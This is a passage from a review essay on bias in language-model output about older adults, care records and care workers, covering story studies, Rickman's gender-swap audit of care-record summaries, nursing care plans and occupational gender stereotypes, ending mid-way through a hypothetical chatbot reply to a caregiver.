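Sojib and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B write stories from the prompt "Generate a 500 word story about [topic] for an older adult", and from versions that replaced "an older adult" with "a younger adult" or "a person". Each model wrote three stories for every prompt. The 22 topics included online banking, making friends, career growth and civic duty, but not health or care. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then recorded each protagonist's age, who mainly solved the central problem, and whether anyone who gave substantial help was younger, older or about the same age.

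Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that the word "for" in their prompts is a weakness in the design. Someone who asks for a story about online banking for an older adult may want something to read to a nervous grandfather, and a story about a patient grandchild would suit him. They also didn't check Claude's coding against human coding. They didn't tell Claude which prompt had produced each story, but it could usually infer the protagonist's age from the text.

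When the prompt specified no age, the models usually wrote about young adults. The protagonists' median age was 30. Only 15 of these 198 stories had a protagonist of 60 or over, and Gemini wrote all 15. Korpan suspected nearly the opposite with his care robot, that an unlabeled user was old or disabled by default. His evidence was weak, but if both patterns hold, older people will appear rarely in generated stories about ordinary life and often in texts about care.

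The table gives the results for each model, with younger protagonists first and older ones second.

| Model | Protagonist solves the problem | Help from another generation | Help from someone of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% / 58% | 25% / 41% | 31% / 8% |
| GPT-5 | 48% / 47% | 48% / 76% | 32% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% / 33% | 19% / 50% | 26% / 17% |
| All three | 57% / 46% | 30% / 55% | 30% / 8% |

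Across all three models, older protagonists solved the problem in 46% of their stories and younger ones in 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap comes entirely from Llama, a 2024 model. In the two newer models' stories, older protagonists solved the problem as often as younger ones. The other 54% of older protagonists' stories were not all rescues, since they include some in which the protagonist and a helper shared the credit equally.

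Protagonists with no stated age did best, at 68%. Specifying either age group seems to have led the models to add a helper, often a mentor when the protagonist was 23.

Older protagonists did not get much more help in total than younger ones. Averaged over the models, the two kinds of help add up to about 60% for younger protagonists and 64% for older ones. In stories by Gemini and GPT-5, older protagonists got slightly less help than younger ones. The main difference was that younger protagonists got help from elders and friends about equally often, while older protagonists got it almost entirely from younger people.

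Some of this is to be expected, because most bank clerks and teachers are younger than 72, just as most are older than 23. But if Claude's coding is right, GPT-5 wrote no stories in which a friend, neighbor or spouse of similar age gave an older protagonist substantial help. A grandson with a smartphone is a plausible helper but not a typical caregiver, and many family caregivers are older adults themselves.

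The study can't show how often older characters gave help. Claude's instructions covered only help that the protagonist received, so a story in which a 72-year-old looked after her husband would look the same in the data as one in which she lived alone. Older mentors appear in some stories about younger adults, though a mentor described as "older" could be only 40.

In Gemini's stories, 64 of the 66 older protagonists were named Arthur. Almost none of them can therefore have been women, although women outnumber men in old age.

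### Help and control

Sojib and colleagues looked for both hostile ageism, such as treating older people as a burden, and benevolent ageism. None of the passages they quote is openly hostile. Benevolent ageism is harder to count because it depends on how people help. Sublett and Bisconti (2019), in *Expanding Benevolent Ageism*, surveyed 135 people aged 65 and over and found that their experiences of it fell into three groups: unwanted help, condescending endearments, and protection or assistance that assumes a failing mind.

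By that standard, much of the help in the stories is harmless. In one GPT-5 story, a grandson enlarges the text on his grandmother's transit app and teaches her the touchscreen gestures. This helps her travel by herself, which Ratzka would probably call independence.

Other helpers take control from the person they are helping. In one of Gemini's stories, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." In another, an automated refrigerator says it has locked the protein drawer for its owner's protection. These passages come closest to portraying paternalistic care. The daughter is a family caregiver who overrules an adult, and the refrigerator does to its owner what Matthew's robot might have done to María.

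Sojib and colleagues support this finding with quotations rather than counts. All their examples of others taking control come from stories about automated systems, one of 22 topics. They read every story about older and younger adults on that topic but only about a third of the stories on the other topics, so they were more likely to find striking examples there. An intrusive machine is also an obvious plot for a story about an automated system, whatever the owner's age.

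A story can also include paternalism to criticize it. One of GPT-5's older characters feels like "a guest in her own life". Sojib and colleagues rightly cite this as an example of lost control, but a character who resents being managed is more assertive than most of the old people in Hong and Choi's descriptions. The story is arguably against ageism if she switches the system off in the last paragraph, but it is a good example of benevolent ageism if she learns to be grateful for the system.

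Some stories praise older characters in a surprised tone, which resembles the inspiration stereotype in stories about disabled people. Llama wrote the sentence that gave the paper its title, "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change," which treats ambition in an older woman as an exception. GPT-5 wrote of a woman who learned to present her work "without apologizing for her age". That line is easier to defend because many older workers face colleagues who doubt them, and a story about her career could reasonably mention that doubt.

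Claude also rated every protagonist's warmth and competence from 1 to 7 and marked any stereotypes it found, including dependence on others because of age. Sojib and colleagues left these ratings out of their analysis. They would have provided a comparison with Hong and Choi's scores on much newer models, but they would not distinguish the grandson from the daughter. Distinguishing them would require coding whether the older character wanted the help and whether anyone listened if she refused.

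## Summaries of care records and nursing care plans

Unlike the grandmother in a GPT-5 story, the person described in a care record is real, and a social worker may read the record before deciding how much care that person gets. Language models already help to produce these records in England. The London School of Economics statement *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that more than half of local authorities use the models to support social workers. The charity CARE (2026) cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 85 authorities using AI transcription tools in social care.

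*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how models summarize care records. Rickman took real records of older people in London, changed only the person's gender, and compared the summaries. One of the four models he tested, Google's Gemma, described men's needs more directly than identical needs in women.

### Two versions of each record

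Rickman began with records from 2010 to 2020 for 3,046 older people receiving care from one London council. From these he took the "pen portraits" in which social workers describe a person's needs at the time of an assessment. He kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and dropped near-duplicates. He also removed any that would no longer describe a comparable situation if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

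Rickman then had Meta's Llama 3 copy each portrait with the spelling and punctuation corrected, and write a second version with the gender swapped. For example, an 87-year-old Mrs Smith who could not move around her flat independently became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with the same problem. A program counted the sentences in both versions and the words in each sentence, leaving out gendered words and very common ones. He discarded every pair whose counts differed. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

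Matching word counts would not reveal a swap of "confused" for "forgetful". But Rickman reports that the words he later counted by theme appeared equally often in the male and female versions, and scores from two sentiment programs did not differ significantly between the two versions. A third program scored them differently, according to an appendix to his working paper, so he stopped using it. Korpan's comparison of disability labels needed a similar check.

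Llama 3 rewrote every description and was also one of the models tested, so it was summarizing its own prose. This may have made it easier for Llama 3 to treat the two versions alike. Rickman found the same pattern of results with about 400 artificial notes, but language models wrote those too.

### Counterfactual fairness

Rickman judged the summaries by counterfactual fairness, a definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A model is fair to a person in this sense if its output would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, with their circumstances otherwise identical. In symbols,

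$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}=y\mid A=a,X=x)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}=y\mid A=a,X=x)\quad\text{for all }y$$

Here *A* is the attribute that should make no difference, such as gender. The person's actual gender is *a*, and *a′* is the other one. *X* is everything else in the record, *Ŷ* is the model's output, and the arrow means we set the gender to the value after it. The formula compares probabilities because a model can give different outputs for the same input.

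The definition is easy to apply to an insurance premium. If Ruth pays £400 and would have paid £350 as a man, the insurer fails the test. Summaries are harder to compare because a model usually words two summaries of the same record differently. Rickman therefore compared the texts' sentiment, how often they used words from four themes (physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language), and how often they used each word.

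A model can pass this test and still write badly about older people. It would pass if it called every 84-year-old "frail and confused", or left out everyone's wishes, because it would be treating men and women the same.

### What the four models wrote

Two of the models, Meta's BART and Google's T5, date from 2019 and served as benchmarks. The other two, Llama 3 and Gemma, came out in 2024. Rickman used small versions with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each model summarized every portrait at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. (LSE calls these "pairs", but there were 14,808 pairs.)

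Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, in any theme or in any single word. It used 13,696 physical-health words for women and 13,618 for men, for example. Gemma used 4.7% more physical-health words for men than for women and 8.1% more mental-health words. It also differed significantly on dozens of individual words, including these:

| Word | Summaries of men | Summaries of women |
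|---|---|---|
| unable | 373 | 276 |
| able | 848 | 689 |
| complex | 167 | 105 |
| disabled | 18 | 1 |
| require | 1,845 | 1,498 |
| happy | 387 | 272 |
| despite | 478 | 753 |
| text | 2,726 | 5,042 |

Each column covers 3,702 summaries, so "unable" appeared about 10 times per 100 summaries of men and 7.5 times per 100 summaries of women. Most summaries of men and most summaries of women contained neither "unable" nor "complex".

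The result for "disabled" is the most lopsided but also among the least reliable. Gemma summarized each record six times, so its 18 uses of the word for men could come from as few as three people. BART did the opposite, using the word 18 times for women and never for men, so a difference like this may be specific to one model rather than a stereotype that models share.

Gemma also used "able" more for men than for women, which is not what we would expect if it simply portrayed women as more capable. "Unable" made up 31% of its combined uses of "able" and "unable" for men and 29% for women. Gemma apparently wrote more about both men's abilities and their inabilities than about women's.

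The gap in health words may be partly due to how the summaries began. Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", while a man's summary started with the man. At the shortest setting, with a limit of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), an opening like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" takes up almost a fifth of the space, leaving less room for her fall or her diabetes. Rickman could test this explanation by telling Gemma to start every summary with the person's name. If the gap shrank, a council using such a model could fix much of the problem by adding the same instruction to its prompt.

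Gemma rarely invented illnesses. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original records and found 18 cases across the four models. The differences therefore come mostly from what Gemma left out of women's summaries. In one pair of summaries, a man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

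Rickman concludes that Gemma underemphasized women's needs, but comparing only male and female versions of the records can't rule out that it overemphasized men's. A third version with no gender would help. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, includes a version that removes the patient's name and gender but keeps the age. If Gemma's summaries of care records edited this way resembled its summaries of the women's records, that would suggest it overemphasized men's needs.

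### The man with no care package

The best-known pair of summaries describes an 84-year-old who lives alone. Gemma generated both from the same record, with only the gender changed. It wrote that the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It wrote of the woman, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

Since Gemma rarely invented details, both summaries could well be accurate. A person can have poor mobility, get no help from the council and still wash without assistance. But a social worker deciding whom to visit first would probably pick the man. His summary includes his medical history, his poor mobility and his lack of a care package. Hers reduces the same health problems to "limitations" and omits that she has no care package.

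"Independent" may even be Gemma's paraphrase of "no care package". If so, it is a poor inference, since many older people in England who need help don't get it. This is also the sense of "independent" that Ratzka rejected.

Rickman chose this pair to illustrate the pattern, and it isn't typical. Gemma varies its wording, so some of the 3,702 pairs would differ this much by chance even if it ignored gender completely. The counts are the evidence of bias, and this pair only shows why they might matter.

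The wording matters because councils allocate care by need. Under England's eligibility rules, in force since 2015, an adult qualifies only if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two of ten everyday outcomes, and this significantly affects their wellbeing. The outcomes include keeping clean and using services in the local community. In another of Rickman's pairs, the man is "unable to access the community", which is close to the wording of one outcome. The matching woman, despite mobility and memory problems, "is able to manage her daily activities". An official who relied on that sentence could conclude that she had no eligible needs.

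### Dignity and the recognition of need

Most of the studies of stories and character sketches criticized models for making older and disabled people too needy. By that standard, the man with no care package is the one harmed, because his summary lists his problems and credits him with nothing. The sentiment programs would tend to rate his summary as the more negative too, since both gave Gemma's summaries of women higher scores than its summaries of men. But in a care record, the more flattering summary may do more harm. The woman could lose hours of care because of hers, which would be an allocational harm, while the man suffers at most a representational harm.

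The sentence in Gemma's summary that understates the woman's needs is also patronizing. Its phrase "despite her limitations" echoes the inspiration stereotype in the biographies that Wu and Ebling studied.

Stressing dependence can also lead to care that people don't want. Gemma wrote that one man with dementia "is unable to meet his needs at home", but that a woman with a matching record "requires assistance with daily living activities". An official might suggest a care home after reading his summary, but a daily visit from an aide after reading hers. If he wants to stay at home, the blunter wording could do him more harm.

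Much of the conflict between dignity and need comes from words that sum up a whole person, such as "independent", "disabled" and "complex". A good summary would replace them with what the person can do, what they can't, what happens when they try, who helps now and what they want. This invented example could describe either of the 84-year-olds:

> Smith, 84, lives alone with no paid care. Washing and dressing without help takes most of an hour and has led to two falls. Smith can't get to the shops, would accept help with shopping, and doesn't want anyone in the bathroom.

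Nothing in this summary is demeaning, and it makes clear that Smith has opinions. It also gives officials grounds for offering care. Under the English rules, people count as unable to do something if they can do it only with help, in significant pain, at a risk to their safety or much more slowly than normal. Smith takes an hour to wash and has fallen twice while doing so, which probably qualifies. A summary that called Smith "able to maintain personal care" would have hidden this.

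Some of the conflict would remain even with perfect summaries. An official with a tight budget may cite Smith's ability to wash alone as a reason to give less help, so applicants have good reason to want their worst day recorded, however humiliating the record is to read. Smith's refusal of help in the bathroom could also count against a later request, but a summary has to include it because otherwise an aide might be sent to give help that Smith has already refused.

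The right emphasis also depends on who will read the summary. BART described a man with dementia who had made friends in his new home, enjoyed singing and had visitors from the army. For the matching woman, it wrote that she needed help with basic care and might wander. A new aide would want both kinds of information. BART also wrote at the end of one woman's summary that she made "unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's. An official might take that as a reason to overrule her, although under English law an unwise decision does not by itself show that somebody lacks the capacity to decide.

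### What the records leave open

Google, replying to The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025), pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, which was by then in its third, and that the company had never said the model should be used for medical purposes. The headline goes beyond the evidence. Rickman told the paper that nobody knows which models councils use, so he can't have shown that their tools downplay women's needs.

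He also chose short portraits, partly because long ones exceeded the memory of the computer he was allowed to use for real records. A model summarizing decades of notes would have to leave out far more, and the differences might be larger or smaller.

Rickman also did not test the effect of age or disability. Nearly everyone in the records was old, and all of them needed care. Researchers could test age fairly simply by changing 84 to 44, keeping the same falls and illnesses, and checking whether the model writes "frail" for the older person and "complex medical history" for the younger one. Disability is much harder to change because much of a care record is about it, and removing a person's stroke would also change their needs. Researchers could instead compare people who need the same help for different reasons, such as a stroke and an intellectual disability.

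The study's largest gap is that it did not measure how the summaries affect social workers' impressions or decisions. Rickman argues, plausibly, that workers' impressions will likely depend on the tone and content of the notes, and that an in-person assessment is unlikely to cancel this out entirely. Researchers could give social workers one summary from each pair and ask how many hours of care they would offer.

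### Newer systems

Rickman published his code and the artificial notes, so his comparison would be easy to repeat with current models, but nobody seems to have published such a repeat. Other studies cover parts of the question.

Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, come closest to testing age in summaries. Working with the Dutch employment and social security agency, they gave 70 short requests, such as for a loan or a transplant, from people aged 25, 45 or 65 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Each model summarized a request, a program hid the words in the summary that revealed who was asking, and the model then decided from the summary whether to approve the request. Age made no significant difference with GPT-4o, and only one result for GPT-3.5 was significant, which could easily be chance.

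When the models decided directly from the full requests, both tended to favor younger people. In English, with the person's gender and background stated, GPT-4o was about two percentage points more likely to approve a typical request from a 25-year-old than from a 65-year-old. A council that checked only its summaries for bias would miss this. But 65 is young for a care recipient, and few of the requests concerned care.

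In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o's advice about dying patients. They asked it 84 pairs of questions that differed in age, ethnicity or diagnosis, such as whether to give opioids to a dying 30-year-old or 90-year-old in pain. Three specialists rated the answers. About 26% of their ratings identified bias, most often because the specialists thought the answer could lead someone to withhold care. The rate was similar for age, ethnicity and diagnosis. The researchers collected the answers in July 2024, and the article appeared in June 2026.

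The best evidence on 2026 models concerns how they respond to patient notes. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral notes about patients with four stigmatized conditions, including sickle cell disease and obesity. They then replaced neutral phrases with ones that cast doubt on, blamed or disparaged the patient, and left the test results unchanged. For example, they described a man who had trouble getting to the pharmacy as "intermittently noncompliant". All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading the altered notes. One such sentence was enough to change decisions. Having the models first rewrite the notes in neutral language did little to prevent this.

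These results make Rickman's concern more credible, since they show that wording alone can affect who gets treated, at least when a model decides. But the altered notes were hostile, unlike Gemma's kind summaries of women. No one has yet tested whether "despite her limitations, she is independent" would also reduce the care a model recommends.

Councils and hospitals usually rely on staff to correct a model's drafts. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,297 sections of notes that commercial AI tools had drafted from conversations in Californian clinics. Terms from a list of stigmatizing language appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and in 24.0% of the versions that clinicians signed. The clinicians added such terms to 4,074 sections that had contained none, and removed all of them from only 2,371.

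The percentages greatly overstate the amount of stigma. More than a third of the terms found in the drafts are "control", which doctors routinely use when writing about blood pressure or blood sugar. The list also includes "declined", although a note that a patient declined a nurse may be the only record of that patient's choice. Still, clinicians also added "poor historian", which describes the patient's account of their own illness as unreliable, so human review can evidently add judgmental wording to a record as well as remove it.

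Findings about one model may not apply to another. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that current models have stable sex biases, but that these differ from model to model. Rickman also found a contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma, so a council would need to test the particular system it buys.

### Nursing care plans for 96 patients

A nursing care plan tells staff what to do for a patient, so it can affect care more directly than a summary. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 care plans in August 2025. Every plan was for the same scene, in which a heart patient needs an intravenous drip, the nurse can't find a vein, and after a failed attempt the patient gets upset and insults the nurse. They varied the patient's sex, income, education, age group and urban or rural residence, which gave 96 profiles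 with 100 plans each.

Two researchers identified eight themes and recorded which ones each plan contained. Advice on communication and emotional support appeared in nearly every plan, whatever the patient's age. Three other themes changed when the patient was 65 or over:

| Theme | Likelihood for patients 65 and over, relative to a younger group |
|---|---|
| Family support | 1.62 times |
| Pain and medication | 1.33 times |
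| Nurse training and review of the incident | 0.78 times |

The coding deserves some caution. Both researchers reportedly coded all 9,600 plans by hand, which would take each of them 480 hours at three minutes a plan. The article appeared 14 weeks after GPT-4 wrote the plans, and it gives no rate of agreement for the coding. However, random coding errors would mostly obscure differences between ages, and the difference in family support is large.

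The family result resembles the finding by Sojib and colleagues that older characters in stories get their help from younger people. GPT-4 also suggested family support more often for patients with less education (1.10 times) and for those in the countryside (1.23 times). It may have brought in relatives whenever it assumed that a patient would cope less well alone. But older patients may also be more likely to want a relative with them, and the theme doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of involving one. Both of these invented instructions would count as family support:

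- "Ask Mr. Li whether he would like his daughter to sit with him."
- "Ask Mr. Li's daughter to make him accept the drip."

More attention to an older patient's pain looks like good care, especially as Bai and colleagues had warned that ageism can lead to undertreatment. If anything, the younger patients were at a disadvantage, since a failed needle insertion is also painful for a 28-year-old. The drop in nurse training is more troubling because it means GPT-4 was less likely to treat the failed attempt as something staff could learn from when the patient was old. GPT-4 may have attributed the failure to the patient's veins, which get harder to find with age, but Bai and colleagues didn't examine the reasons.

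Two cardiology nurses, each with more than 15 years of experience, then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5 for safety, completeness and how well they would work in practice. The average was 4.47. Plans for patients aged 65 and over scored 0.10 points higher for completeness than plans for middle-aged patients, 0.09 lower for practicality and 0.03 lower for safety. None of these differences was significant, and the margins of error make a gap of much more than 0.2 points unlikely. The largest difference between men and women was in safety, where plans for men scored 0.34 points higher.

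Bai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wrote shorter, more prescriptive plans for disadvantaged patients, which they compare to paternalistic communication, but they report no measurements of length or tone. In their discussion, they also claim that low-income patients got less family support, but their reported result for income was about changes to the patient's surroundings.

The ratings can't show whether the plans were paternalistic toward older patients, because none of the three scales measured respect or choice. A plan that had Mr. Li's daughter make the decision for him could still be rated safe, complete and easy to carry out.

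## How language models portray nurses, nannies and other care workers

Care workers appear in many of the texts discussed so far, but mostly in the background, like the devoted aide who dresses Ruth. Several studies have had models write about nurses, nannies and other workers directly. Nearly all of them count how many of the characters are women. Very few examine the characters' skills, so the evidence on who the care workers are is much better than the evidence on whether models portray care as skilled work.

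### Women in 106 occupations

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story about a person with a given job, including the person's full name. They collected 75 stories per model for each of 106 occupations, or 79,500 in total. A program inferred each character's gender from the name and matched human labels for 98.77% of a sample of 3,000.

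Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 occupations, and men did in 5. That count of 35 probably understates how far any single model's characters skewed toward women. In every model, men were fewer than 20% of the characters in the median occupation, so women must have made up more than 80% in at least 53 occupations. The 35 may therefore include only occupations on which the models agreed. That would also help explain why *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version with only six models, counted 58 such occupations out of 100.

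Chen and colleagues suspect that developers' later training of the models caused this tilt. They cite GPT-2 XL, which predates the heavy use of such training and made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in nearly every other way.

The tilt makes results for care jobs harder to interpret. If a model makes nearly everybody a woman, its nurses will be women too, whatever it associates with nursing. Rankings avoid this problem because they ignore the overall level. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most to least male in each model's stories. They compared this order with US labor statistics and with ratings, published in 2003, of how male or female people consider each job. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

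$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of jobs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs of jobs}}$$

A score of 1 means two rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means they agree on half of them. All ten models scored higher against the ratings than against the labor statistics, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the stories follow human stereotypes more closely than they follow the workforce.

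The difference between a model's agreement with the ratings and its agreement with the labor statistics is often small. GPT-4o scored 0.57 against the ratings and 0.54 against the statistics, which means it agreed with them on about 78% and 77% of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest gap, agreeing with the ratings on 73% of pairs and with the statistics on 67%. The statistics also use broader categories than the ratings, such as combining writers and authors, which could lower every model's agreement with them.

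The study shows individual care jobs only as colored cells in a chart. Chen and colleagues discuss just one of them, emergency medical care, which they class among the neutral or slightly male jobs. The models' stories gave this job mostly to women, contrary to the stereotype, perhaps because the models tended to choose women in general.

### Where the male nurses went

*Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* (Menz, Kuderer and colleagues, 2024) has the best figures for a single care job. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 each write 500 very short stories about nurses, 500 about doctors and 500 about surgeons.

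| Job | Women in the stories, lowest and highest model | Women in US Census data |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 98% to 100% | 88% |
| Doctor | 50% to 84% | 39% |
| Surgeon | 36% to 80% | 18% |

Most of the models overstated the share of women by more percentage points for doctors than for nurses. But only about ten of the 2,000 nurses were men, compared with about 240 expected at the census rate.

Menz and colleagues then added adjectives for personality and seniority. When they asked for an arrogant, impolite or unempathetic doctor or surgeon, the models made fewer than 12% of the characters women. But at least 92% of nurses were women with every group of adjectives, including the unkind ones.

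The share of nurses portrayed as women depends on the prompt. Menz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 made 58% of nurses women, compared with 100% in the stories in their own study.

One explanation for the missing men is that models repeat the most common type of worker instead of reproducing the real mix. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues had four models write over 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. They measured variety with Shannon entropy. If a share *p* of the workers in a job are women, its entropy is

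$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a job's gender split equals 1 when the job is evenly split and 0 when all its workers are the same gender. Nursing scores 0.53 at the census figure of 88% women and 0.14 at 98%. Averaged over all 41 occupations, the real workforce scored 0.66 and the models scored between 0.15 and 0.45. A model that always picks the more likely gender will leave out a 12% minority in any job, even without a specific stereotype about nursing.

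This can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes pick the less likely gender. Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav (2024), in *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models for inspiring stories about 20 professions. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 stories about nurses, and none of the nurses were men. Its butchers and farmers were all men, but it wrote no male software engineers, although 80% of American software engineers are men. For this model at least, the complete absence of men isn't limited to care work.

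The link between women and care also looks weaker when the prompt specifies the person instead of the job. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) varied a job seeker's gender and nationality and found that models recommended health and care jobs to women only slightly more often than to men. That category includes physicians, though, so the difference for nursing alone could be larger.

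Male nurses thus disappear from these stories much as helpful husbands did from the dementia fiction, where wives and daughters did the practical care.

### The kind nanny and the rugged miner

Readers can't tell from a nurse's gender whether a story treats her as competent. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) compared how three models described men and women in 63 occupations when the prompt specified no gender. Across many occupations, words such as "empathy", "passion" and "advocate" were more typical of the women. But the study left out any job in which one gender made up less than 10% of a model's characters, which would exclude nursing wherever nearly all the nurses were women, as they were in Menz and colleagues' stories.

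A word like "empathy" is also hard to interpret in a description of a care job. Empathy is part of good nursing, and mentioning it alongside clinical judgment is a compliment. The stereotype appears when a description mentions warmth but leaves out judgment, so researchers have to count mentions of both.

In *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Sun and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 tell stories about couples, such as a nanny and a miner, and say something about each person separately. They combined 30 jobs in every possible pair and collected 2,610 stories. In the stories, nannies were women 3.5 times as often as men, and babysitters were women twice as often as men.

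The design probably made these ratios smaller. In 95% of the stories the couple were a man and a woman, so when a nanny's partner was a babysitter or a secretary, one of the two was usually a man. Nine of the nanny's 29 possible partners had stereotypically female jobs. If GPT-3.5 had made the nanny a woman half the time with those nine and every time with the other 20, about 84% of nannies would have been women, which is fairly close to the actual 78%.

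In the one nanny story that Kotek and colleagues print, Sarah is "a kind and gentle nanny" with "a natural talent for taking care of children". She has a heart of gold, and all her families love her. The phrase "natural talent" presents her ability as innate, and the printed passage doesn't mention training, experience or anything she has learned.

The story doesn't mention any training for her partner Jack, the miner, either. He is tall and muscular, his hands are rough from years of labor, and he works long hours in dangerous conditions. So the story contrasts kindness with effort more than with skill. It makes Sarah's job seem effortless next to Jack's, although looking after other people's children is tiring and presumably requires knowing things like how to help a choking child.

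This story is a single example from an old model, and Kotek and colleagues cut part of Sarah's description when they printed it. They counted the characters' genders but not their traits, so their results don't show how common this way of writing about care was.

### Images of nurses

A study of image generators, not language models, suggests that the portrayal of nurses depends on the type of nursing. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (2024), van Kolfschooten and Pilottin gave Midjourney and DALL-E 3 a small set of prompts and generated four images per prompt with each. For "nurse taking care of a patient", the nurses were always women, who held patients' hands and comforted them instead of treating them. For "a critical care nurse treating a patient", the nurse was a man doing more complex medical work.

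A model can reasonably depict critical care as more complex work, but it has no good reason to change the nurse's gender, since the word "critical" doesn't indicate whether the nurse is a man.

The prompts also changed "taking care of" to "treating", and a picture of somebody holding a patient's hand fits "taking care of" much better. Finding out which words made the difference would require also testing "a nurse treating a patient" and "a critical care nurse taking care of a patient". With so few pictures, the result is best taken as a reason to run that test on text, where researchers could check whether "nurse" alone produces descriptions of comfort and "critical care nurse" produces descriptions of expertise.

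### Aides, care-home staff and migrant workers

Nobody appears to have published a study of how language models describe home care aides, care-home staff or migrant care workers. Studies of nurses are a poor substitute. Nurses have a license and a recognized profession, so a model could easily portray them as skilled and home care aides as merely devoted.

The research on race doesn't fill this gap. Van der Linden and colleagues found that all four models overstated the share of housekeepers who are Hispanic by roughly 48 percentage points, and that 99.9% of Gemini 2.5's housekeepers were Hispanic. Averaged over all occupations, the models also understated the share of Black workers by about nine points. But housekeeping isn't care work, and these results can't be used to predict how models would describe a home care aide.

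*Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* uses home nursing in China as its example, but it examines how models assign nurses to patients rather than how they describe them.

The counts of gender and race also can't show whether models ever write about a 67-year-old aide or a deaf nurse, although many family caregivers are older or disabled.

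Some of the data needed for a better study is already public. Each profile that van der Linden and colleagues generated includes an age, a salary, the worker's motivations and a short biography. They generated 10,000 profiles per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 from a fourth, so there should be about 31,000 nurses and as many childcare workers. A researcher could count how many are over 60 and how many biographies mention a disability. The motivations would also show whether models cite compassion, rather than an interest in doing the work well, more often for care workers than for, say, electricians.

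### Could the two stereotypes support each other?

Portrayals of care workers as merely kind and of care recipients as passive may reinforce each other, but none of these studies measured whether the two occur together.

When a story leaves out the instructions of the person receiving care, it can also leave out evidence of the care worker's skill. For example, if an aide gently lifts Ruth's arm into a sleeve while Ruth does nothing, the reader learns only that the aide is gentle. If the aide is just as gentle but supports the arm below the elbow, the way Ruth showed her, the reader also learns that she has a technique and that Ruth taught it to her.

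The effect could also run in the other direction. If a story treats care as an act of love, the recipient has little reason to give instructions, because nobody needs to be told how to be kind. A recipient who corrects the aide may even seem ungrateful, so one who smiles fits the story better.

In the image study, the nurses held hands, and the people receiving elderly care all sat, looked unwell and looked up at the professional. But the two sets of pictures came from different prompts, and the prompt "person receives elderly care" already implies that the person needs help.

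There are also two reasons to doubt the argument. First, stories that emphasize a care worker's skill can neglect the recipient, just as stories that emphasize kindness can. An expert who always knows best leaves a patient little to decide, and a critical care patient may be unconscious. Second, a 100-word story about a nurse has hardly any room for the patient's wishes or the nurse's training, so both might be missing only because the story is short.

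An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would ask a model for scenes of equal length in which an aide helps someone dress. They would vary whether the prompt calls the aide "kind" or "well trained" and, independently, whether it says that the recipient likes things done her own way. Readers who hadn't seen the prompts would then count the recipient's decisions and the aide's skilled actions.

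If the argument is right, models should describe care recipients as making more decisions when the aide is well trained, and aides as showing more skill when the recipient likes things done her own way. If recipients are instead quieter when the aide is well trained, asking models to show more respect for care workers' expertise could worsen their portrayals of older and disabled people.

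## Chatbot answers to family caregivers

Family caregivers ask chatbots about real relatives, whereas the nurses and nannies in these stories are invented. The relative usually takes no part in the conversation, so the chatbot has only the caregiver's account. That account is mostly about problems, because people tend to ask for advice when something has gone wrong.

Suppose Ruth's son types, "My mother is 79 and has bad arthritis. Last week she left a pan on the stove. How do I stop her cooking?" A chatbot could answer like this:

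> You're right to be worried, and she's lucky to have you. At her age, the safest option is to take the knobs off the stove and arrange meal deliveries. If she gets upset, you can stay calm and distract her with something she enjoys.

Or like this:

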